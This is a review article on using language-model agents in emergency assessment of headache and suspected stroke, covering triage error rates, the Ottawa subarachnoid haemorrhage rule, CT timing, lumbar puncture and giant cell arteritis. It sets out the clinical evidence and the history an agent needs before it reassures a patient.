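# Language-model agents in the emergency diagnosis of headache and suspected stroke: safety, validation, regulation and liability

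## Emergency headache, suspected stroke and where software enters

Language-model agents are programs that converse in ordinary language and act on the information they gather. In medicine, they question a patient, consult the record and recommend what to do next. Hospitals, ambulance services and technology companies now use such programs, or simpler related ones, to help decide who needs urgent care.

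Headache and suspected stroke are hard to diagnose in an emergency. Most people who go to hospital with a headache not caused by injury have something harmless, such as migraine. A few have a must-not-miss diagnosis, a condition that is uncommon among people with the symptom but kills or does lasting harm if treated late. One example is subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain and is most dangerous when it comes from a burst aneurysm. Another is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that mostly affects people over 50 and can cause permanent blindness. A stroke, in which a blocked or burst vessel damages the brain, may also begin with a headache.

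### How often a headache is dangerous

Non-traumatic headache accounts for 1 to 4% of all emergency department visits, according to Happonen, Nyman and colleagues (2026) in *Emergency MRI in acute dizziness and headache*. Kelly, Kuan and colleagues (2021) collected the records of 4,536 adults with non-traumatic headache at 67 hospitals in ten countries for *Epidemiology, investigation, management, and outcome of headache in emergency departments (HEAD study)*. Doctors found a serious cause in 323 patients (7.1%), including 50 strokes, 44 subarachnoid haemorrhages and 11 cases of giant cell arteritis. About 84% of all the patients went home, and eleven died in hospital.

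The study that found 7.1% left out people for whom headache was only an accompanying symptom, which removes many strokes. It also took the diagnosis at the end of the emergency visit as final, so a haemorrhage that the doctors missed would count as a benign headache. In a smaller cohort, reported in *Copeptin for risk stratification in non-traumatic headache in the emergency setting*, 75 of 391 patients (19.2%) had serious causes. The share evidently depends a good deal on which patients a study enrols and which causes are classed as serious.

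A headache can have a serious cause even when it starts gradually or the patient's neurological assessment is normal. Of the 323 patients with a serious cause in the HEAD study, 153 described a headache that came on gradually. Kelly, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *What Proportion of Emergency Department Headache Patients With Normal Neurology...*, combined these data with data from patients in Colombia and found a serious cause in 4.8% of those whose neurological assessment was normal.

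Delay matters most visibly in stroke, because the treatments that reopen a blocked artery work only in the early hours. Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, traced 831 stroke patients who were first assessed by the emergency call centre in Bergen, Norway. Of the patients with a blocked artery who called within 24 hours of their symptoms starting and got a top-priority ambulance, 43.9% received clot-dissolving drugs and 12.7% had a procedure to remove the clot, compared with 13.9% and 2.9% of the other patients. The call-takers' decisions do not explain the whole gap, because the second group includes people who called more than a day after their symptoms started and had somewhat milder strokes overall.

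Treating every suspected stroke as a real one can also cause harm. A patient whose migraine looks like a stroke may receive clot-dissolving drugs unnecessarily. Happonen and colleagues point out that these drugs can cause bleeding in the brain, though less often in such patients than in people with a real stroke.

### Four places where an agent can sit

Suppose a 58-year-old woman gets a sudden, severe headache at home one evening. Her right arm feels heavy for a few minutes. She has had migraines for years and thinks this may be another.

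The patient may begin by asking a chatbot. More than 300 million people a week put health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and since July users in the United States have been able to let it read their medical records. OpenAI executives say they do not intend it for diagnosis or treatment, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports. People with a bad headache will presumably still ask it whether they should go to hospital. Advice to the patient at home is the first place where software enters, and only the patient sees the output and can correct it, although she asked because she did not know the answer. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) found that the service under-rated 52% of the emergencies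 in a set of written cases, although it did recognise classic ones such as stroke, according to a summary by epocrates.

England is building a public version in the NHS App, a triage tool that adapts its questions to the patient's replies. NHS England has promised it to every user of the app by April 2028 (*NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care for millions*). The tool either directs the patient to a service, anything from an emergency department to self-care, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. Clinicians who receive that information can catch an error early, but if the app sends a patient to a pharmacy, no professional can catch the error until she arrives.

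The second place software enters is the emergency call and the ambulance. If her husband rings, the call-taker has to judge her condition without seeing or examining her, and stroke symptoms can be vague. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* describes this difficulty. If an agent listens in and prompts the call-taker, the call-taker remains in charge and can ask another question or ignore the prompt.

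Some services go further. *911 gets an AI assist* (Poltorak, 2026) reports that New Orleans is deploying AI to answer some of its 911 calls. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the city's fire department did this without the public knowing. In a pilot at a cancer centre in North Carolina, a voice agent cut the share of calls that went straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, according to *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026). When an agent speaks first, the caller hears its output directly, and a nurse or dispatcher can correct only what reaches them. An ambulance crew is better placed to catch errors, because it can examine the patient's arm and speech and compare them with what the software suggested.

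Most headache patients do not call an ambulance. In the HEAD study, 65% went straight to the emergency department. For them, the triage desk, the third place where software enters, is the first contact with a professional. A nurse decides how long each patient can wait. Staff put 1.7% of the headache patients in the most urgent category and 47.7% in the non-urgent one. Software at the desk suggests a level of urgency from information such as the arrival note, pulse and blood pressure. The nurse sees the suggestion and can overrule it, but the patient usually does not know about it. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence...* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation of one such tool, in which nurses using it identified patients who needed critical care more accurately. If the nurse and the software both underestimate the urgency of the woman's case, the next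 chance to catch the mistake is when a doctor calls her in, which may be hours later.

That doctor's assessment is the fourth place where an agent may be used. The agent may read the record, list possible diagnoses and propose a scan. The doctor has the best means of checking its output because they can compare the history with an examination. The history and examination can differ widely. In the HEAD study, 152 patients reported new difficulty speaking, and examination confirmed a speech problem in 15, of whom ten had a serious cause. Some of the others had probably recovered by the time they were examined. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should have corrected it, can make the doctor's check less effective. The check can also suffer if an agent took the history earlier, because the notes may not show which questions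 it failed to ask.

Doctors in the HEAD study sent 36.6% of patients for computed tomography (CT), and 82% of those scans were normal. But a normal CT rules out some conditions far better than others. According to Happonen and colleagues, CT shows only about 30% of strokes from a blocked artery in patients complaining of dizziness.

### What a language-model agent does differently

Emergency services used decision aids long before language models existed. The simplest is the fixed questionnaire. Bergen's call-takers use one in PDF form, turning to the relevant page, such as the one on stroke symptoms, and comparing the caller's complaints with the criteria listed. SNNOOP10 is a checklist of 15 warning signs for headache, which *NÃO É PRIMÁRIA* (Leone, Menezes Segundo and Meira, 2025) explains and adapts for Portuguese speakers. Anyone can read a fixed questionnaire in full before it goes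 into use, and the same answers always lead to the same result, but symptoms that aren't on the list have no effect.

Image-reading programs are narrow in another way. They take in a scan and return an alert, for example for suspected bleeding, but have no part in deciding who gets a scan. Iversen and colleagues built a less narrow program, which turns the audio of an emergency call into text, adds the patient's hospital history and prescriptions, and returns only the probability of stroke. The caller can say anything, but the program does not ask questions.

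A language-model agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out several steps itself. The model is trained on enormous amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever it receives, so it can accept any text as input. This helps in emergency care because, as *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* observes, much of the information is in free-text notes that older machine-learning systems struggle to use. The woman with the headache can mention her arm in passing, in her own words, and the agent may pick it up.

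The output is also open-ended and can differ between runs on the same case. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* warns that wording, framing and clinically irrelevant details can all change the advice. In the earlier triage tests that *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites, agreement between models and human raters ranged from 0.125 to 0.899, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those tests used different models, cases and methods, so the spread is not due to the models alone. Unlike checklists, language models also sometimes invent facts.

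In the intermediate steps, an agent chooses its next question, decides whether to open the patient's record, judges when it has enough information and, in some products, alerts someone. If it never asks how quickly the headache came on, every later step relies on an incomplete history, however much medical knowledge the model has. A test that gives the agent a complete written case will not detect this failure.

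### Counting the mistakes

Any of these tools, like any nurse, can under-triage or over-triage a patient. Under-triage assigns less urgent care than the condition needs, which delays treatment for someone who is seriously ill. Over-triage assigns more urgent care than necessary and uses up beds, scanners and ambulances that other patients may need.

Suppose 71 of 1,000 emergency patients with headache have a serious cause, the proportion found in the HEAD study, and a tool flags 90% of the serious cases and clears 80% of the rest.

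| | Serious cause | No serious cause | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags as urgent | 64 | 186 | 250 |
| Tool clears | 7 | 743 | 750 |
| All | 71 | 929 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 64 of 71, or 90%. Specificity is the share without it whom the tool clears, 743 of 929, or 80%. Both take the diagnosis as given and ask what the tool did. A clinician looking at a flag wants to know the reverse, how likely it is that this patient is ill. That is the positive predictive value: 64 of 250, or 26%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who really are free of serious disease, is 743 of 750, or 99%. The 7 are the under-triaged patients and the 186 the over-triaged ones. (Real triage scales have more than two levels, often five, so a patient can be one step too low or several.)

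The tool's accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is 81%. A program that labelled every headache harmless would be correct for 929 of every 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 93%, yet miss every serious case. For subarachnoid haemorrhage alone, which affects about 10 in 1,000 of these patients, the same program would score 99%. The negative predictive value also makes the tool look better than it is, because 93% of these patients were free of serious disease before the tool was used.

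A high proportion of emergencies in the test cases can also distort a score. Half of the 50 written cases in the urology study needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent every patient to hospital would have scored 50%.

Predictive values are especially sensitive to the proportion of calls that involve a stroke. The Bergen model had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6% on a set of calls in which 23% of the patients had a stroke, so a little over half of its alarms were correct. Strokes are far rarer in ordinary calls, at roughly one in every 100 in Bergen. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 2,100 alarms in 10,000 calls, of which 81 would be strokes, a positive predictive value of 4%.

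A service can usually raise sensitivity by accepting more false alarms. In the English ambulance records studied in *Ambulance service call handler and clinician identification of stroke in North East Ambulance Service*, call handlers gave 1,047 calls the code for suspected stroke. Of these patients, 134 had a stroke, giving a sensitivity of 51.5% and a positive predictive value of 12.8%. Counting every call in which the handler's record mentioned stroke raises sensitivity to 76.8%. This catches 65 more strokes but means treating 863 more calls as possible strokes.

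In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning Compared With Conventional Triage*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) modelled AI-assisted triage for emergency departments as a whole and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. These projections rest on assumed thresholds and disease rates, and nobody has yet observed the effects in patients. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. It does little when the scanner is idle, but when ten people are already waiting, an unnecessary scan delays other patients.

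### Who is involved

The same parties are involved whenever something goes wrong with one of these tools. The patient supplies the history and suffers the harm. The clinician, a term that here includes triage nurses and paramedics, follows or overrides the output. The hospital or ambulance service buys the tool and decides where to use it and who sees its output.

A medical product built on a language model often involves two companies. The developer builds the product and states its intended use, meaning what it is for, who uses it and on whom. The model supplier trains the language model and may know little about how any one hospital uses it. OpenAI fills both roles when a patient consults ChatGPT directly. The regulator decides whether the product counts as a medical device and, if it does, what the developer must show before selling it.

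Hospitals and model suppliers are already in a "standoff" over who will control agents and take responsibility for them, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He said that, for now, the healthcare provider is liable in most US states.

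## Headache: finding subarachnoid haemorrhage and giant cell arteritis

An agent that helps to assess headaches has to help find both subarachnoid haemorrhage and giant cell arteritis, and for either condition one missing fact can make otherwise reasonable advice dangerous. Subarachnoid haemorrhage has to be found quickly, because the danger to the patient and the accuracy of the tests both change within hours. Giant cell arteritis does not show on the plain scan that finds bleeding, so somebody has to suspect it and ask the right questions.

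A burst aneurysm has a roughly 8 to 23% risk of bleeding again within the first 72 hours, according to *Diagnosis of subarachnoid haemorrhage* (Gillespie, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2025). *2026 ESO-EANS-ESMINT guidelines on management of aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage* (Etminan, 2026) gives a mortality of up to 50%, and all the European specialists who voted on the guidelines backed treating the aneurysm within 24 hours. Patients who arrive awake and talking have the most to lose from a second bleed (Thompson, Venturini and colleagues, 2025, *Multicentre study of the role of lumbar puncture*), and they are presumably also the easiest to mistake for people with migraine.

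### Which headaches need a scan

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, tells clinicians to find out how fast the headache came on and how long it took to reach its worst. The classic warning sign is a thunderclap headache, which is severe and peaks almost at once. Many doctors define this as peaking within one minute, NICE allows one to five minutes, and the Ottawa rule, described below, counts only pain that peaks instantly. An agent should therefore record how many minutes the pain took to peak as well as the word "thunderclap", which a patient may use for any very bad headache.

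The most useful British evidence comes from *Subarachnoid haemorrhage in the emergency department (SHED)* (Roberts, Hirst and Birse, 2024), which enrolled 3,663 adults at 88 emergency departments between March 2020 and February 2023. All were alert and had a headache, not caused by injury, that peaked within an hour. The study excluded anyone with a focal neurological deficit (such as a weak arm), a known brain tumour, or three or more earlier headaches of the same kind. Doctors investigated the patients as they normally would, and the researchers followed everyone for 28 days and confirmed 237 haemorrhages, a prevalence of 6.5%. This is far higher than the prevalence of about 1% in the HEAD study, which included headaches that came on gradually as well as suddenly.

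Sudden onset did little to show which of these patients had a haemorrhage. Among those who had a scan, 70.5% of people with a haemorrhage and 63.3% of people without one described a thunderclap headache. Vomiting (57% against 28%) and neck pain or stiffness (64% against 38%) were better guides, but neither is close to conclusive. In 14 of the 237 haemorrhages, the pain took between ten minutes and an hour to peak. More than half of the patients with a haemorrhage did not come by ambulance, so arriving without one gives an agent at a triage desk little reason to rule out a haemorrhage.

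Doctors have tried to turn such features into a rule. According to Rawson, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic evaluation of suspected aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage after negative CT*, the Ottawa subarachnoid haemorrhage rule is the only one for these patients that has held up in several independent groups. It calls for investigation if any one of six things is true:

- the patient is 40 or older
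- the patient has neck pain or stiffness
- a witness saw the patient lose consciousness
- the headache began during exertion
- the headache was a thunderclap
- the patient cannot bend the neck fully when examined

The limits on the rule's use are as important as its items. It is for alert patients with a new, severe headache that peaked within an hour and did not follow an injury. According to the box in *Updates on aneurysmal subarachnoid hemorrhage*, it excludes people with a new neurological deficit, an earlier aneurysm or subarachnoid haemorrhage, a brain tumour, or recurrent headaches (three or more episodes over at least six months). In *External validation for sensitivity of the Ottawa subarachnoid hemorrhage rule*, Suzuki, Itokazu and Tokuda (2021) reviewed ten years of haemorrhages at a Japanese hospital and found that only 56 of 280 patients met the entry conditions.

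The 58-year-old woman with a sudden headache, described earlier, falls outside the rule both because her arm felt heavy for a few minutes and because she has had migraines for years. Her age would have sent her for investigation anyway, so an agent that ignored the entry conditions would do no harm in her case. But a 35-year-old woman with the same arm symptom, whose headache built up over half an hour, could pass all six items, and an agent that never asked about weakness would wrongly clear her. The last item also requires someone to examine the neck, so an agent talking to a patient at home cannot complete the rule.

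Used within its limits, the rule misses very few haemorrhages, but it also rules out haemorrhage in very few patients. In the 2,131 patients used to refine it, its sensitivity was 100% (95% confidence interval 97.2 to 100) and its specificity was 15.3%. Rawson and colleagues report a pooled sensitivity of 99.5% and a pooled specificity of 23.7% from eight studies. At that pooled specificity, strict use of the rule would send 76% of patients without a haemorrhage for further tests, according to *Management of patients presenting to the emergency department*.

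Roberts and colleagues found that the rule had a lower sensitivity (98.3%) and specificity (8.1%) in British patients. At those rates, it cleared about 280 people, four of whom (1.4%) had a haemorrhage. Only people under 40 can pass the rule, so the fair comparison is with everyone under 40 in the study, 2.0% of whom had a haemorrhage. This is a small reduction in risk for a rule with so many conditions. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) still recommends it for ruling out a haemorrhage. An agent can reasonably use the rule as a reason to investigate, but should expect to reassure very few patients with it.

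If suspicion remains, NICE recommends that anyone outside hospital go to an emergency department immediately. In hospital, a senior clinician should see the patient urgently and, if the headache is still unexplained, order a plain CT scan of the head.

### What a normal scan means, hour by hour

Fresh blood looks bright on a plain CT scan, one without injected dye. Over the following hours and days the fluid around the brain dilutes the blood and the body breaks it down, until the two look alike on the image. A normal scan therefore means less the later it comes. The results from SHED show by how much:

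| Time from onset to scan | Patients scanned | With haemorrhage | CT sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Risk left after a normal scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 hours | 772 | 101 (13.1%) | 97.0% (92.5–99.2) | 0.5% |
| 6–12 hours | 708 | 55 (7.8%) | 94.5% (86.5–98.5) | 0.5% |
| 12–18 hours | 323 | 17 (5.3%) | 94.1% (75.0–99.7) | 0.3% |
| 18–24 hours | 205 | 12 (5.9%) | 75.0% (47.3–92.8) | 1.5% |
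| 24–48 hours | 419 | 20 (4.8%) | 75.0% (54.4–89.6) | 1.2% |
| 2–7 days | 653 | 25 (3.8%) | 56.0% (37.9–73.0) | 1.7% |
| 7–30 days | 151 | 4 (2.6%) | 25.0% (1.3–75.1) | 2.0% |

Over the whole of the first 24 hours, sensitivity was 94.6% (95% confidence interval 91.0 to 97.0). The scans missed ten haemorrhages, and further tests confirmed an aneurysm as the cause in only two. Most of the misses were non-aneurysmal bleeds, which are less often fatal and rarely need surgery. The risk of an aneurysmal haemorrhage after a normal scan within 24 hours was 0.1%. One of the two patients with a missed aneurysmal haemorrhage had a thunderclap headache and a strong family history of aneurysms, and the doctor had ordered a scan of the arteries on arrival. This case supports asking patients about their family history.

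The last column of the table comes from Bayes' rule, which combines the risk before the test with the accuracy of the test. If p is the risk beforehand, the risk after a normal scan is

p × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × specificity].

Among 1,000 patients scanned within six hours, 131 have a haemorrhage at a prevalence of 13.1%. With a sensitivity of 97%, CT detects 127 of these and misses 4. The other 869 patients all have normal scans, because specificity in this window was 100%. So 873 patients have a normal scan, and 4 of them (0.5%) have a haemorrhage.

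Suppose the agent recorded the wrong day, and the patients were actually scanned between 24 and 48 hours after onset, when sensitivity was 75%. CT then misses 33 haemorrhages, and the remaining risk is 33 in 902, or 3.7%. This somewhat overstates the effect of the error, because people who arrive late tend to start from a lower risk. At that group's prevalence of 4.8%, the remaining risk is 1.2%. Even so, the wrong onset time has multiplied the remaining risk by between two and eight, and the scan report would not show the error.

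The acceptable level of risk is a matter of judgement. Roberts and colleagues cite a survey in which emergency consultants would, on average, accept a risk of up to 2.8% after such tests, and neurosurgeons, neurologists and neuroradiologists up to 1.1%. A normal scan up to 18 hours after onset would meet the specialists' limit, although the upper ends of the confidence intervals exceed it.

The sensitivities may be slightly too high. The scan helped to define who had a haemorrhage, and only about a third of patients with a normal scan had a lumbar puncture, so the study relied on 28 days of follow-up to find haemorrhages in the rest. The study also closed well short of its planned 9,000 patients, which is why the intervals are wide. These figures exclude anaemic patients (haemoglobin below 100 g/L) because their blood is harder to see on CT, so an agent ought to check the patient's haemoglobin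 before quoting the 0.5% to a doctor.

### Lumbar puncture or a scan of the arteries

A lumbar puncture draws fluid from around the spine with a needle, to look for blood that the scan did not show. The most reliable evidence is bilirubin, a yellow breakdown product of blood that takes hours to form, so NICE asks doctors to wait at least 12 hours after onset. A patient with a normal scan at seven hours may have to stay another five for the test. An agent without the onset time may recommend the puncture too early, or interpret a clear sample as proof that there was no bleed.

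Accuracy also depends on the method used to assess the colour of the cerebrospinal fluid. In the pooled studies that Rawson and colleagues report, spectrophotometry detected every haemorrhage, with a specificity of 95.2%. Visual inspection, still the usual method in North America, had a sensitivity of 84.9%.

Lumbar puncture has drawbacks. The needle can nick a blood vessel and put blood into the sample, which happened in up to 24% of punctures in one series. In the studies that counted complications, 5 to 10% of patients returned to the emergency department or needed admission. In SHED, 97% of the punctures done after a normal scan were negative.

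The alternative is CT angiography, in which staff inject dye and scan the arteries. It takes minutes and can show an aneurysm directly, but not whether the aneurysm has bled, and about 2 to 3% of people have an unruptured one. Rawson and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 729 patients with acute headache, a normal examination and a normal plain scan. Angiography found an aneurysm in 5.4%, but researchers could clearly link the findings to the headache in only 1.6%. A patient may therefore leave hospital worried, and perhaps facing a risky procedure, because of a finding unrelated to the headache. A normal angiogram doesn't exclude a haemorrhage either, since some haemorrhages have no visible source.

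The choice between the two tests should depend on several facts about the patient. A new neurological deficit or drowsiness favours angiography first, and so do blood-thinning drugs, which make lumbar puncture dangerous. Pregnancy and kidney disease favour lumbar puncture. An agent that has read only the scan report will not have this information.

The agent also needs to be configured to follow a specific guideline. After a normal scan more than six hours from onset, NICE tells doctors to consider a lumbar puncture. ACEP accepts either lumbar puncture or CT angiography and wants the doctor and patient to choose together. The 2023 guideline of the American Heart Association and American Stroke Association gives lumbar puncture its strongest class of recommendation, which also covers patients with a new neurological deficit. Two American hospitals could therefore configure the same agent differently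 and both be following a national guideline.

Short summaries can omit a guideline's qualifications. Rawson and colleagues quote the heart association's guideline, which says the Ottawa rule "may be reasonable" for identifying patients at high risk. AAFP's *Management of Patients With Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a digest for American family doctors, restates this advice more firmly, saying that doctors can rule out an aneurysmal haemorrhage in patients with none of the six items. An agent that retrieves the digest instead of the guideline will be more confident in the rule than the guideline's wording supports.

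### Whether an early scan is enough on its own

If a scan within six hours is normal, NICE advises against routinely offering a lumbar puncture, and ACEP accepts that the scan rules out a haemorrhage if the neurological examination is also normal. The NICE committee judged the evidence on early scans to be good and considered the risks of lumbar puncture. Doctors would have to do lumbar punctures on about 658 more patients to find one extra haemorrhage, according to the pooled figures in Rawson and colleagues.

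Thompson and colleagues, representing the Society of British Neurological Surgeons, object to the six-hour rule. They collected data on 10,187 confirmed haemorrhages over three years from 25 of the 31 neurosurgical centres in the UK and Ireland. In 55 patients with a burst aneurysm, about 1% of the aneurysmal cases, a scan within six hours was negative and a lumbar puncture then gave the diagnosis. In another 72 patients, the blood was visible on the first scan, but the radiologist reported it as normal and corrected the report later. The neurosurgeons argue that the studies behind the rule used expert readers who were looking for blood, whereas a trainee may be reading scans at night in an ordinary hospital.

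Gillespie and colleagues pooled six studies of early scans and found a sensitivity of 99.5% (interval 94.1 to 100%). They assume that the UK has 4,800 haemorrhages a year, so doctors would miss about 24 a year (interval 0 to 278) if they stopped doing lumbar punctures after early scans. They rated 36 of the 63 studies in their full review as having a high risk of bias, and they recommend a lumbar puncture when suspicion is strong.

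The two sides disagree less about the numbers than about what to do about them. The audit's 55 cases come to about 18 a year, which is not far from 24. But the audit started from confirmed haemorrhages and did not count the people who had a normal early scan and were fine, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk for the next patient with a normal scan. If finding one more haemorrhage takes 658 further tests, all of them lumbar punctures with the complication rates above, about 33 to 66 people will return to hospital. A death or lasting disability may well outweigh those return visits, but that is not obvious.

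For most patients, an early CT scan seems to be enough to rule out a haemorrhage if the onset time is reliable, the neurological examination is normal, the patient is not anaemic, the scanner is modern and the person reading the scan is competent. NICE asks for a radiologist to read it, and the American Heart Association asks for a board-certified neuroradiologist. An agent could check these conditions and show the doctor which ones it cannot confirm. It should not rule out a haemorrhage just because it found "CT normal" in the notes, and even NICE's wording allows a lumbar puncture when a doctor still strongly suspects one.

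### Giant cell arteritis

Giant cell arteritis almost never occurs before 50 and is most common in people in their seventies. Portman and Herman (2025), in *Clinical Decision-Making Case*, give an incidence of about 19 per 100,000 in the United States, 21 in Scandinavia and less than one in East Asia. They add that recent studies show rising incidence in Hispanic and African American people, so ethnicity is a poor reason to dismiss the diagnosis. About one in 400 headache patients in the HEAD study had giant cell arteritis.

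Giant cell arteritis typically causes a new headache in an older person, sometimes with a tender scalp, jaw pain on chewing (jaw claudication) or temporary loss of sight, but many patients do not fit this pattern. In *Headache as the most common manifestation of giant cell arteritis*, Osiowski, Osiowski and Taterra pooled data on 9,971 patients and found a new headache in 75.7% and scalp tenderness in 39.1%. An agent that considers the disease only when a patient reports a new headache will miss about a quarter of cases.

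van der Geest, Sandovici and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Symptoms, Physical Signs, and Laboratory Tests*, reviewed 68 studies of 14,037 people with suspected disease, of whom 30.5% had it. They express the value of each finding as a likelihood ratio, the number by which the finding multiplies the odds of disease. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

| Finding | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
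|---|---|---|
| Limb pain on use (limb claudication) | 6.01 | 0.83 |
| Jaw claudication | 4.90 | 0.68 |
| Thickened temporal artery | 4.70 | 0.61 |
| Platelets above 400 × 10⁹/L | 3.75 | 0.62 |
| No pulse in the temporal artery | 3.25 | 0.70 |
| ESR above 60 mm/h | 2.40 | 0.42 |
| Scalp tenderness | 1.85 | 0.77 |
| ESR above 40 mm/h | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| Loss of vision | 1.48 | 0.92 |
| Headache | 1.33 | 0.61 |
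| Raised CRP | 1.27 | 0.40 |

(ESR, the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, and CRP, C-reactive protein, are blood tests for inflammation.)

A patient with a 30.5% chance of giant cell arteritis has odds of 0.44. Jaw claudication raises the odds to 2.15, a probability of 68%. An ESR of 40 or below lowers the same patient's probability to about 7%, which is hardly safe when the patient's sight is at risk. The likelihood ratio for limb claudication is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.38 to 26.16. van der Geest and colleagues could not establish whether the ratios are independent, so an agent should not multiply several of them and present the result as a probability. They conclude that no single finding can confirm or exclude the disease.

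Headache looks almost useless in the table because symptoms like it had led doctors to suspect giant cell arteritis in nearly everyone studied. The ratios apply to patients whom a doctor already suspects of having the disease, and an agent at a triage desk sees a different population. At triage, a new headache in someone over 50 is a reason for the agent to ask about chewing and eyesight. Few patients will mention jaw pain at meals unprompted, and its absence does little to rule out the disease, because only 37.5% of people with giant cell arteritis have jaw pain.

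A normal plain head CT is no evidence against giant cell arteritis, because the scan shows bleeding and large changes in the brain but not an inflamed artery wall in the scalp. Portman and Herman note that the diagnosis doesn't require a head scan, but their teaching case includes one because an older patient with an unusual headache and a neurological deficit may have something else. The danger is that, after a normal scan, the notes record that a serious cause is excluded, and an agent summarising those notes repeats it.

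When doctors strongly suspect giant cell arteritis, they usually start high-dose steroids the same day and confirm the diagnosis afterwards, because prompt treatment can prevent blindness. In van der Geest and colleagues' review, 21.7% of patients with the disease had some loss of vision, though this figure may be inflated because eye departments ran a fifth of the studies. Patients without headache or the other typical head symptoms tend to be diagnosed later, and may go untreated while doctors investigate other causes.

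Unnecessary steroids also do harm, because treatment lasts a year or more and long courses can cause infections, diabetes and fractures. An agent that labelled every older person with a headache as a probable case would put many people on these drugs who don't need them. Doctors confirm the diagnosis with an ultrasound scan of the arteries or a biopsy, in which a surgeon removes a piece of the temporal artery. A positive biopsy is strong evidence, but only 73.8% of the patients pooled by Osiowski and colleagues had one, so a negative result doesn't rule out the disease. Steroids also lower the blood markers, so an agent interpreting a normal ESR has to check whether the patient had already taken a dose.

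### Other vascular causes

A patient without a haemorrhage or giant cell arteritis may still have another dangerous condition. Roberts and colleagues found 183 patients with some other serious disease, compared with 237 who had a haemorrhage. Yao, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Post-stroke headache*, single out three vascular conditions in which headache can be the warning sign. Cerebral venous thrombosis is a clot in the veins that drain the brain. The headache often builds over days, and pregnancy, recent childbirth and the contraceptive pill raise the risk. Cervical artery dissection is a tear in the wall of a neck artery, typically with pain on one side of the neck and sometimes after a minor strain, and it can lead to a stroke. In reversible cerebral vasoconstriction syndrome, the brain's arteries narrow temporarily, often causing several thunderclap headaches over days or weeks. A plain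 CT can be normal in all three. Scans of the arteries or veins can show them, but a doctor needs enough of the history to order the right scan.

### How often clinicians miss these conditions

An agent should be judged against how well doctors do without it. In SHED, doctors did well at detecting subarachnoid haemorrhage, and an agent would have to be very good to improve on their results. None of the 395 patients they chose not to scan was found to have a haemorrhage in the next 28 days, and of the 237 haemorrhages, one was found only at follow-up.

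However, the study's doctors had the help of a checklist covering the onset time and every item of the Ottawa rule, which is more than a busy department normally records. The study also excluded people who were confused or had a focal deficit, and those who had come back with the same headache, some of whom a doctor may have wrongly sent home the first time. Its result is a baseline for alert patients with a sudden headache and a careful history. In the neurosurgical audit, the 72 bleeds that were first reported as normal on the scan made up about 1% of the 6,815 aneurysmal cases. Neither study counts people who were sent home with a diagnosis of migraine and then died or never reached a neurosurgeon.

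There is much less evidence on giant cell arteritis. Portman and Herman gave a simulated case to 18 trainee emergency doctors. One missed the diagnosis, and only that trainee failed to start steroids. The trainees were being examined on a typical case and knew there was something to find. Their miss rate of one in 18 is therefore probably lower than in ordinary practice, and with so few participants, the true rate for such an exercise could be several times higher or close to zero.

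Some patients are at greater risk of a missed or delayed diagnosis. NICE warns that people whose haemorrhage causes vague symptoms are more likely to go undiagnosed, and tells clinicians to find a witness when a learning disability, a language problem or reduced consciousness keeps the patient from describing what happened. Roberts and colleagues note that non-white patients in American emergency departments are less likely to get a scan. People with giant cell arteritis who lack the typical head symptoms wait longer for a diagnosis. An agent depends on the patient's description even more than a doctor does, so it may well fail on the same people. A developer who wants to claim that an agent outperforms clinicians will have to test both on the same patients, including people from these groups.

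### What an agent must know before it reassures anyone

The work-up above gives a minimum list of facts, some of which come from the patient or a witness and others from the record or an examination.

| Fact | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Clock time of onset, and how sure the patient is | How far to trust a normal CT, and when a lumbar puncture becomes useful |
| Minutes from onset to the worst pain | Whether to suspect a haemorrhage, and whether the Ottawa rule applies |
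| Age | From 40 the Ottawa rule calls for investigation; from 50 giant cell arteritis is possible |
| Weakness, numbness, trouble speaking, seizure, blackout or drowsiness, even if it has passed | Rules out reassurance by the Ottawa rule and may put angiography first |
| Neck pain or stiffness, vomiting, onset during exertion | Raises the suspicion of a haemorrhage, or of a torn neck artery |
| How this headache differs from earlier ones | Whether a history of migraine explains anything |
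| Earlier aneurysm, haemorrhage or brain tumour; aneurysms in the family; recent head injury | Puts some patients outside the rule and may justify more tests after a normal scan |
| From age 50: pain on chewing, any change in sight, tender scalp, limb pain on use | Whether to do blood tests and consider steroids the same day |
| ESR, CRP and platelets, and whether the patient has already taken steroids | How likely giant cell arteritis is, and whether normal results mean anything |
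| Pregnancy or recent birth, contraceptive pill, blood thinners, kidney disease, anaemia | Which test is safe, how to read a CT, and whether to look for a clot in the veins |
| If there was a scan: what kind, at what hour, and who read it | Which conditions it can exclude |
| Examination of the nerves, the neck and the temporal arteries | Whether any of the rules above can clear the patient |

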